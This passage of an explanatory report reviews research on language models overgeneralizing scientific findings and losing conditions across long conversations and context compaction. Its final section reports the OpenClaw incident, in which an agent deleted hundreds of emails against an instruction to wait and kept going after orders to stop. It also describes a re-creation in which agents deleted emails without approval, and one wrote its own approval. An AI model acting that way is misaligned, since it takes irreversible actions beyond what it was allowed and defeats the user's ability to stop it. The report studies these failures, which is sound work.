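Across models, the accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.90 compared with the simple prompt (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The evidence for this average effect is not overwhelming, since the p-value of 0.02 is only just below the study's threshold of 0.025. The effect also varied widely between models. DeepSeek's generalized summaries rose from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The systematic prompt had no clear effect overall.

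Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies might backfire, like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. A simpler possibility is that the prompt didn't mention scope. A model could follow the instruction and still write "Dulaglutide is effective", which is not obviously inaccurate. That would explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

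The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, although only 400 of the summaries came from the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found the reverse for certainty, but they used different models and tasks, so the results don't strictly conflict.

### The comparison with human summaries

For the 100 full-length articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human-written *Journal Watch* summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 30% of the human summaries were generalized, for instance, about 68% of the models' summaries would be, a little over twice as many. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

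The odds ratio of 4.85 is an average of very different results. Four of the six sets of model summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, with odds ratios from about 2 to 6.5. The odds ratio was about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and about 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude or Llama models.

*Journal Watch* may be an unusually strict comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that its authors are specialists writing for other specialists, and that people in press offices or marketing may have more reason to exaggerate. The exaggerated British press releases described in the previous section support the second point.

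Coverage of the study itself also left out limits on its findings. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts covered 600 summaries and no version of Llama. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes the models as reaching "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases, but the study did not assess whether any of the broader conclusions were accurate. The 4.85 figure is best read as showing that the three models in that comparison generalized more than careful experts do. It doesn't show that they generalize more than the average person who writes about science.

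### Whether a broader sentence is an error

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study treats ordinary inference as a mistake. He argues that abstracts are short and cautious by design, while readers expect a summary to include some of the interpretation that researchers put in a paper's discussion section. A summary that includes it will therefore always look too broad next to an abstract.

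Peters and Chin-Yee had partly anticipated this. They accept that generics can be warranted and that members of the public want to know what a result means for them now. They answer that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in the text. That seems right for a user who can't see the source and so can't tell which parts the researchers wrote and which the model inferred. It is less convincing for someone who asks a chatbot what a paper means.

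Abstracts in many fields may also be less cautious than Grawitch suggests. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. If so, a model that broadens a medical abstract is adding to an already fairly strong claim. Thelwall's ratings come from a single model, though, and they measure the strength of claims rather than their scope.

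Generics don't mean "all" or even "most". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* gives the example "books are paperbacks", which is false even though most books are paperbacks. Lemeire, who helped Peters and Chin-Yee label their data, argues in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?* that what a scientific generic implies depends on the field. A social psychologist would know that the paper title "Americans overestimate social class mobility" means that the average estimate was too high, not that most Americans get it wrong. Lemeire warns that a newcomer to the field would probably misread it. People who ask a chatbot to summarize a paper outside their own field are newcomers in this sense.

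The generic form is not uniquely misleading either. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues review experiments on how people learn about invented groups in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*. In one, both "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" and "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees" led people to expect the same of a new Zarpie. Adding "most" to the dulaglutide summary would therefore do little good, and the summary should instead state the dose and the 26 weeks.

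### What the coding picks up

The coding was fairly reliable. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. (Peters and Chin-Yee describe only this coder as blinded.) The use of a single mark per text is a bigger problem. One generic sentence makes a whole summary count as "generalized", however careful the rest is, and a longer summary has more chances to include one.

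The breakdown for the older models also suggests that changes in verb tense accounted for most of the new generalizations. With every prompt, the number of summaries that counted as newly generalized is exactly the number that went from past to present tense. With the simple prompt, for example, both numbers are 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41 for GPT-4 Turbo, 43 for Llama 2 and 10 for Claude 2. This match isn't very surprising, because every generic is in the present tense by definition, but it means a model could lower its score considerably just by writing "was" instead of "is".

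With the simple prompt, the four older models together added a recommendation to 19 summaries and removed one from 30, so they showed no general tendency to turn descriptions into advice. However, a single unwarranted "should" can do more damage than a change of tense.

So it matters whether readers notice tense. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence findings from psychology and medicine. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the questions 50 times each and included those answers in the averages.

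On a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", the past tense lowered ratings by 0.36 points compared with the generic, and hedging lowered them by 0.30. Past-tense findings were slightly more believable than generics (by 0.05 points), while hedged ones were less believable (by 0.14). A summary can therefore stay within the scope of a study without sounding unsure of the findings. The differences are modest, however, and psychologists responded to the past tense more strongly than laypeople did, so "in this 26-week trial" would probably make the scope clearer to a lay reader than "was" would.

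### Whether newer models are still worse

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models were mostly worse than older ones. On the simple prompt, the number of generalized summaries rose from 51 to 89 between versions of Llama. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 34 to 50 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. They treat Claude as an exception because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts, but its count also rose, from 19 to 31 to 40.

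With only 100 abstracts, a non-significant result is weak evidence that a model's summaries are no broader than their sources. The study lists ChatGPT-4.5 (41) among the six models whose summaries were significantly broader, but not Claude 3.7 (40). Their p-values were 0.047 and 0.064, both above the study's 0.025 threshold for that analysis.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the cause is preference training, which may reward confident, widely applicable answers. Their follow-up survey offers some indirect support. When asked how best to report a statistically significant finding, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose a generic statement with no qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, once explaining that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched those of the humans. However, choosing a phrase in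 a survey differs from writing a summary, and a model's explanation of its choice is weak evidence of what caused it.

All ten original models are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the same broadening. He calls this result anecdotal. He used only one article, the Peters and Chin-Yee paper itself, which is not a typical test because it is about the dangers of dropping qualifications.

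The closest thing to an update is a study of a harder task. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for documents and write cited reports. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent gathered supporting evidence from the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A model judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, with 3 or more meaning a material overstatement. One recurring pattern was "scope expansion", in which a report turns a result from one experimental setup into a general rule.

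Depending on the set of questions, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol materially overstated 25 to 27% of its conclusions, Claude Opus 5.5 overstated 45 to 54%, and Gemini Deep Research overstated 85 to 93%. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The rates also include other faults, such as ignoring conflicting evidence.

Recent models still make claims broader than their sources. But systems released at around the same time differ so much that "newer models are worse" is no longer a useful summary, if it ever was. Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 advice to prefer Claude for science summaries may also be out of date, because the two GPT systems did better here on every set of questions. Singha Roy and colleagues tested no older versions, so it remains unknown whether any of these systems is better or worse than its own predecessors.

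The finding that asking for accuracy backfires has not carried over to this setting either. Singha Roy and colleagues instructed two of the systems to calibrate their claims to the evidence. When the models used web search as before, this instruction lowered the share of overstated conclusions from 61% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 29% to 26% for GPT 5.6 Luna. When the researchers also gave the models the full text of the cited documents, the share fell to 25% for Sonnet 5 and 12% for Luna. For the original reports, Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so in many cases the model may never have retrieved the restriction that its report left out.

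## Conditions in later turns while the whole conversation is still in view

When the homeowner asks at turn 20 where things stand, the model's input usually still contains the exact text of turn 3, including "if", "probably" and "for the main house only". A reply might still omit these qualifications for several reasons, which call for different remedies. If the model makes too little use of old text, repeating the condition should help. Repetition would help less if the model has since written "The policy covers the damage" and is now copying that.

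### How a model can miss text it still has

A language model produces each word by weighing the text before it, a process called attention. The weights add up to a fixed total, so as the text grows, each part gets a smaller share on average. If all turns are equally long, turn 3 is a third of the text when the assistant finishes writing it and a twentieth by the end of turn 20. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues proposed this kind of "attention decay" in 2024, after finding that models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Attention decay is still a hypothesis, and a model can learn to give an old sentence a large weight when that sentence matters.

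The model also reads its own replies. Suppose that at turn 9 the homeowner asks about the deductible, and the assistant writes, "Since the policy covers the damage, you would pay the first $1,000." That sentence is newer than the one at turn 3 and leaves out the condition. If the model repeats it at turn 14, the transcript will contain two unconditional versions and one conditional one. This resembles the chains of rewrites described earlier, except that the original is still available.

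An assistant can also start to treat an assumption as a fact. To work out the homeowner's costs at turn 9, it has to assume that the insurer will pay. This is harmless as long as the assumption stays with the calculation, but it becomes an error when the assistant repeats the $1,000 at turn 14 as what the homeowner owes, without the assumption. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a closely related error, in which a model acknowledges evidence against its earlier interpretation but still gives an answer shaped by that interpretation. On this view, an assistant needs to track which assumptions are tentative, which are confirmed and which it should discard, as well as what people said.

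### Instructions split over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) report the best-known experiment on this subject in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving math problems, and split each into small pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

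All 15 models did worse when the instruction was split across several messages, scoring 39% lower on average than when it came in one message. GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on math and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models given the same pieces in a single bulleted list scored 95% as high as they did with the original instruction.

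These conversations were short, so earlier text losing influence over many turns can't be the main explanation. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped as soon as the instruction was split into two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference.

The models could often solve the split tasks, but not reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Setting the temperature to zero made answers to single messages much more consistent but helped little in conversations, where one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

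Early answers seem to be part of the problem. On the code and math tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first gave a complete answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that an early answer contains guesses about missing details, which later conflict with what the user says. Correct programs were also 27% longer in the split conversations, as if the models had patched an old attempt instead of starting again. The link between early answers and low scores is only a correlation, though, and a vague or difficult task might cause both.

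In all of these tasks the user eventually supplies every missing fact, so the experiment mostly measures whether a model revises a provisional answer. In the insurance example, a model would fail to do this if the homeowner said "day 45" at turn 9 and the model still said at turn 20 that the policy covers the damage. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the user never supplies the missing fact, such as the date, and nothing prompts the model to revise its answer.

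### The effect of the model's own replies

Laban and colleagues also tested two kinds of reminder on four of the tasks. In one, the user restated everything in a final message. In the other, every message repeated all the earlier pieces. The average scores were:

| Model | Whole instruction at once | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns | With a final recap | With a recap every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
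| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The final recap recovered about half of the loss. Scores were still 14 to 18 points lower than with the single list alone, even though the recap put the same information in the newest message. Fading can't explain that gap, because the model had just received every fact again. The likely cause is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers.

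*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested this more directly with 48 of the same math problems. Models answered with either the full conversation or only the user's messages in view. Removing the model's own replies raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 69% to 90% and Mistral-7B's from 6% to 35%. Llama 4 Scout's rose from 85% to 96%, though that increase could be due to chance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports a similar partial recovery on multi-turn math.

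With its earlier replies in view, Mistral-7B unexpectedly tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn, when it already had everything it needed. In effect, it kept a condition that the user had already met. So a model's earlier replies seem to make it more likely to continue as it did before, which may mean being too cautious as well as too bold. If so, an assistant that repeats "if you reported it within 30 days" every time coverage comes up should be less likely to drop the phrase later, although none of these experiments tested that.

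This problem can also affect newer models. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an outdated price after the user had revised it several times, because the old values in its own replies interfered with the update. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable.

Deleting the assistant's replies works in math problems because every fact comes from the user, but it doesn't solve the problem of lost qualifications. In the insurance example, the "if" is in the assistant's reply at turn 3, so deleting that reply would delete the condition too.

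### Suggestions that the user turned down

A premise that someone raises but never adopts is a purer test of whether a model confuses supposing with asserting. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models this way, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. It reused 414 of the split tasks and had the user suggest a change partway through. In one task, the user is buying 4 bags, asks about buying 2 instead, and then decides to stay with 4. The correct total stays $300, but a model that adopts the rejected suggestion will answer $150.

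| What happened in the conversation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Split over turns, nothing added | 55.4% |
| Split, plus two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Split, plus a change the user accepted | 49.9% |
| Split, plus a change the user rejected | 47.4% |

Chen and colleagues examined the tasks that a model solved without the suggestion but failed after the user made and rejected it. The rejected content appeared in 60% of those wrong answers. Accuracy fell further with more rejected suggestions, at least for the four models in the main comparison. Four rejected suggestions lowered it by 21 points, while four rounds of clarification lowered it by 8.

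This is good evidence that models sometimes treat a premise that was only mentioned as if it applied. But the effect of a single rejected suggestion is modest, only 3.6 points larger than the effect of harmless extra talk. Also, finding the rejected content in an answer doesn't prove that it caused the error.

The much larger drop from splitting the task varies with the subject. On code, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 97% to 88%. On database queries, five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks, despite large differences in general ability. The cause is probably either something about those tasks or a habit the models share. A habit seems more likely, because the self-training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed 75 to 100% of the gap between single-message and split tasks.

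### Drift without contradiction

An assistant could record every condition correctly and still give an answer that violates one. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, distinguishes this failure from self-contradiction, which is more obvious. The test has 816 puzzles about logic grids, schedules and seating plans. Each runs for 4 to 10 turns and adds one to three constraints per turn, such as "Bob is not on Tuesday". A ledger stores the constraints that the model extracts from the conversation, and a logic program called a solver checks both the ledger and the model's latest answer.

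Let L be the ledger and A the answer. L is satisfiable if at least one arrangement meets every constraint in it. Then there are two ways to go wrong:

- Contradiction: L is not satisfiable.
- Drift: L is satisfiable, but L and A together are not.

A ledger that lists Bob as both working and off on Tuesday is contradictory. If the ledger correctly lists him as off but the schedule has him working, the error is drift, which a check of the ledger alone would miss.

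Kawada gave four open-weight models up to two chances to repair each faulty answer, with feedback from the solver. For each model, 98 to 100% of the remaining errors were drift. Qwen3-32B had 66 contradictions among 3,504 remaining errors, and the other three models together had 3 among 7,862.

The design made contradictions rare because the puzzle generator accepted only constraints that could all hold together. The ledger could become contradictory only if the model extracted something incorrectly. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often assistants contradict themselves when users give them conflicting instructions. It does show that a system can keep a consistent record and still get many answers wrong.

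Kawada calls the failure forgetting, partly because accuracy falls so steeply with each turn. Even with repairs, gpt-oss-120b, the largest model in the test, went from 93% at turn one to 40% at turn ten. But there is a duller explanation. About 1.7 constraints arrive per turn, so there are about 17 by turn ten. If a model broke each constraint 5% of the time, whatever its age, the chance of a fully correct answer would be

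0.95^1.7 ≈ 0.92 at turn one, and 0.95^17 ≈ 0.42 at turn ten

This is close to the observed decline. The calculation treats the constraints as independent, which they aren't in a seating plan, but it shows that the curve alone can't establish that the model forgets old constraints. Putting the ledger into the prompt at every turn, without repairs, also changed accuracy by only about 3 points in either direction. If forgetting were the main problem, this reminder should have improved accuracy more, unless the ledger itself was often wrong.

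Kawada's definition of drift works well for side constraints. If the user has said "do not delete anything until I confirm", an early deletion is incompatible with the ledger, and the solver would catch it. But the solver would miss the lost condition in the insurance answer, because "the policy covers the damage" and "if the damage was reported within 30 days, the policy covers it" can both be true. Catching it requires a stricter test of whether the ledger entails the answer. Kawada suggests using entailment for ordinary conversation but did not try it.

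### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

Şenol's second experiment used much longer conversations. Over 100 turns, the user reported changes to a budget, a warehouse's stock, the contents of laboratory containers or a project's milestones, and each time asked a question with one exact answer. For example, a user might report that warehouse B has received 40 crates of a part and then ask how many it holds. The models received either the whole conversation or only the newest message plus a short summary of the current state, which a solver had computed.

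| Model | Turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Turns 21–100 with verified summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Accuracy also collapsed in the conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, so harder questions don't explain the collapse. After turn 20, accuracy in those conversations was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

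The solver could derive every fact in the summary from the user's messages. But the summary gave the current state in a few hundred tokens, while the full prompt had grown to tens of thousands by turn 100. A checked summary can protect information because the model no longer has to find the relevant facts and combine them correctly each time. In the insurance example, a checked note that preserves the 30-day condition might serve the homeowner better at turn 100 than a complete transcript.

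However, Şenol's summary shortened the input, removed the model's earlier mistakes and did most of the arithmetic. Şenol therefore presents the result as a test of a remedy, which leaves the cause of the collapse open. The difference from Kawada's experiment makes sense, because Kawada's ledger listed the constraints and left the model to solve the puzzle, while Şenol's summary gave the model a correct, worked-out state.

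Restated conditions need to be accurate. *StateWise* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B followed 89% of active constraints at the first turn and 65% at the eighth. Asking the model to list its constraints before each answer made it less likely to follow them. The lists matched the constraints actually in force only 0.3% of the time, since the model omitted some rules and invented others. A summary that wrongly says "policy covers storm damage" would preserve that error just as effectively as it would preserve a correct claim.

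Users would have trouble noticing the collapse, because asking again would often produce the same wrong answer. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, its repeated replies to the same message became more alike in wording, and their final answers still agreed 64% of the time near the end.

All three models are old or fairly small by the standards of late 2026. Şenol couldn't include a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions were too easy for it in the preliminary single-turn tests. It is unknown whether today's best models would collapse in the same way over 100 turns.

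### Reminders and condensed histories

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, question whether drift keeps growing at all. They had small and medium-sized open models play customers in simulated retail and airline conversations, each with a goal to pursue. At every turn they computed

D = KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the model's set of probabilities for the next word and p is GPT-4.1's, given the same goal and conversation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. D settled around a steady level instead of climbing. When the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 20.4 to 17.6, and across models a model judge's ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.6 on a five-point scale.

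To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in D from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + b × D

The change is zero when D equals −a/b, and the paper interprets a negative slope b as a force pulling the model back toward its goal. But random fluctuation around a fixed average also produces a negative slope, because a lower value usually follows a high one. The data support the simpler claim that divergence stayed within bounds in fairly short conversations.

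These results make it likely that reminders help models keep to a goal, but D does not measure compliance, because a model can follow every instruction and still differ from GPT-4.1 in style, or break an important one while closely resembling it. Laban's recaps are more direct evidence, since they raised the share of correct answers. Both studies suggest partial recovery, and both required someone to know what to repeat.

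Condensing the history is another way to bring important text closer to the question. In *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B rewrites the conversation four turns at a time, guided by worked examples of what to keep word for word, merge or drop. A simple rule exempts dense passages from rewriting. The method removed up to 72% of the history in ten-turn conversations.

With the condensed history, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.8% on tasks that call software tools, from 83.5% to 84.8% on math and from 74.7% to 77.3% on code. It fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on recalling earlier content, the task closest to repeating a condition. Across all ten datasets, the difference was not statistically significant. Much of this may be noise, since accuracy on the database task rose by 2.5 points even though the average history shrank only from 105 tokens to 104. Singh and colleagues showed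 that much of a short conversation is unnecessary for these tasks. They did not check whether the condensed history kept hedges and conditions, which studies of compaction address more directly.

### Long contexts in 2026

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information at the start and end of a long input better than information in between. Laban and colleagues saw a similar pattern across turns. When the user supplied new documents at each turn, 20% of the citations in the eighth summary went to documents from turn 8, while 8% went to documents from each of turns 2 and 3.

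By 2026, the problem depended heavily on the model. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, long contexts hurt Claude Sonnet 4 but had little effect on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants could still use earlier evidence as a conversation developed. GPT-5 did so at all three stages for 76 of 100 items. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse, and its failures were increasingly losses of attribution, in which it confused where information had come from.

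A model can recall a condition and still fail to apply it properly. In *Hy-MultiTurn*, Grok 4.5 recalled that a user had a cat and identified lilies as poisonous to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them. The benchmark also tests whether models wait to act until the user's conditions are met. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 64.8% and the worst scored 49.8%, the smallest gap among the benchmark's six skills. Waiting for a condition is apparently hard even for models that differ widely in other respects.

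### Hedges, confidence and "if" rules across turns

No published study appears to have put a conditional claim in an assistant's reply, left the condition open, and checked whether later replies kept it. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) comes closest. One of its five categories consists of rules that a model should apply only when a condition is met, and the paper tests whether the model can recall a rule separately from whether it follows the rule. But the user sets these rules, whereas the insurance condition is part of the assistant's own claim. The category also has only 25 test cases per model, spread over five conversation lengths, which is too few for a reliable rate at any one length.

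Studies of hedging and confidence measure something broader than the loss of particular qualifications. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scores conversations between models and finds more hedging in early turns and more agreement in late ones. A drop in average hedging could mean that claims lost their hedges or that the conversation moved to a less doubtful subject.

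Other researchers compare a model's confidence with how often it is right. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) shows that a user's attempts at persuasion can make the two match less closely. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, find that common methods of estimating confidence often fail to show confidence rising as the model receives useful information. Even with a reasonable estimate of its confidence in an answer, an assistant could still leave "probably" out of its reply.

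Laban and colleagues' conversations contain some of the missing evidence. They sorted the models' replies into seven types, one of which gives different answers for different cases. For example, the dog is now 50 meters away if it started in the house and 100 meters away if it started at the park. In their published analysis, they don't track whether the models kept these conditions in later turns.

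The experiments show that models can overlook or misuse text that is still in view, and that their own earlier replies contribute to this. They can't show how often models lose conditions. A 36-point drop on split tasks includes bad arithmetic, faulty code and misread requests, and a model that breaks a constraint might still recite it correctly when asked.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. The assistant's sentence in turn 3 would stay the same, and the homeowner would later say "day 10", say "day 45" or never give a date. In half of the conversations, an assistant reply in between would say that the policy covers the damage, without mentioning the condition. If the condition disappears mainly in that half, copying is the problem. If it disappears equally often in both halves, and more often in longer conversations, the model is probably using older text less.

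## Users' conditions when a conversation is compacted

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model manage someone's email and calendar. Yue's request ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue ordered it to stop, but it continued until Yue ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

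Yue said the agent lost her instruction when it compacted the conversation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, and that she called the switch to her much larger real one a "rookie mistake". Compaction can't fully explain the deletions, because Yue also ordered the agent to stop after they began, and she posted screenshots of those orders (Krebs on Security, 2026). The summary that lost her first instruction can't have lost these later ones, since she hadn't sent them yet.

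### From full history to summary

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most current agents run on. The program sends the model the full history, which consists of the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tools, such as a page of emails. The model replies with text, a tool request, or both. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again. It repeats this until a reply contains no tool requests, and only then takes the user's next message. If OpenClaw worked this way, an order to stop would have waited while the deletions continued.

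The history grows with every pass, and when it reaches a set share of the context window, usually 90 to 95%, compaction starts. The program prompts a model, normally the one the agent already uses, to summarize the history. The summary replaces the history, and the agent resumes, often with a short instruction to continue.

The full transcript usually remains in storage, so the program could write a fresh summary from it each time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that having Claude Fable 5 condense 800,000 tokens into 100,000 would cost $8 for reading and $5 for writing, and that the writing alone would take about 26 minutes. Agents therefore build each summary on the previous one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows users a warning that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

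Summary prompts differ in whether they mention constraints. *Lost in Context Compaction* reproduces two such prompts. Under Anthropic's default prompt, the summary should include anything that would help continue the task, such as its current state and next steps. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has seven fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. If Yue was right about the cause, her instruction was lost even though the summary had a heading for constraints.

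### The inbox experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Zhiqi Wang and colleagues re-created the incident with a simulated inbox of 460 emails. They told an agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told to. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the same model compacted it with the Pi prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never approved a deletion.

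| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 of 100 |

The deletions mostly followed summaries that had lost the instruction. Of the 25 sessions whose summary kept the instruction, 2 had a deletion (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). The 100 sessions aren't independent trials, because the researchers produced 20 summaries and continued each one five times with different wording. The 25 sessions therefore come from just five summaries.

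In one session, the summary dropped the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked for suggestions. A summary like that may explain why restating the constraint helped only partly, since the agent was reminded to wait but still told that its task was to delete emails. In one of the 13 remaining failures, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and then deleted an email, treating the condition as met although the user hadn't approved anything. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool, and eventually removed eight emails.

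### How many side constraints survive

The inbox tests one instruction. For a broader measure, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints, three of each of these types:

| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the assistant may do | Draft emails, but leave the sending to the user |
| Information | What it may reveal or record | Keep the user's phone number out of every file |
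| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of its replies | Write numbers as words |

They inserted these constraints one at a time into conversations of about 100,000 tokens from three sources: ordinary chats with ChatGPT, an agent's work with software tools, and long research sessions. They used 50 conversations from each source, for a total of 750 tests per source. In the standard version, the constraint appeared once, in the user's first message, after the words "For the rest of this session".

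GPT-5.4 judged retention, or whether the summary still stated the constraint. Its verdicts matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries checked. To measure compliance, the researchers gave a model the summary and a request that tested the constraint. For example, the user asks the model to email Sarah, and the model chooses between showing a draft and sending the message.

A model that has never seen the constraint will still pick the right option about half the time. Effective retention corrects for this:

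effective retention = (c_summary − c_none) / (c_restated − c_none)

Here c is the compliance rate when the model has only the summary, the full conversation without the constraint, or the summary with the constraint restated right after it. When gpt-oss-120b used the Pi prompt on the tool-use conversations, these rates were 60.7%, 46.1% and 98.4%, so the score was (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%. A score of zero corresponds only approximately to keeping no constraints, because LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens text by deleting less informative words, kept none in these conversations and still scored 7.5%.

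Even with the full conversation in view, compliance in the tool-use conversations was just 65.1%, or about 36% on the same scale, so much of the shortfall came from the model's poor use of an instruction 100,000 tokens back rather than from compaction. Compaction looked worse when the researchers tested six of the constraints and let the model write and call tools freely. Compliance was then 73.4% with the full conversation and 31.8% with the summary, barely above the 27.8% of a model that had never received the constraint.

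The share of constraints that the summaries retained was:

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
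| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline retention figure of 17% is the plain average of these 24 numbers. It combines two methods that write no summary and keep almost nothing, three open-weight models that average 9%, and GPT-5.4-mini, which averages 50%. GPT-5.4-mini's test was also harder in one respect, because its conversations were 220,000 tokens long. Because the methods differ so much, the average is a poor guide to how any particular assistant performs.

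### What helps a constraint survive

Users' conditions are most likely to survive compaction when the conversation is short. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as conversations grew. The summaries barely grew. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 530 tokens for a 10,000-token conversation and 630 for one ten times as long, so the longer conversation had a much smaller share of its content in the summary.

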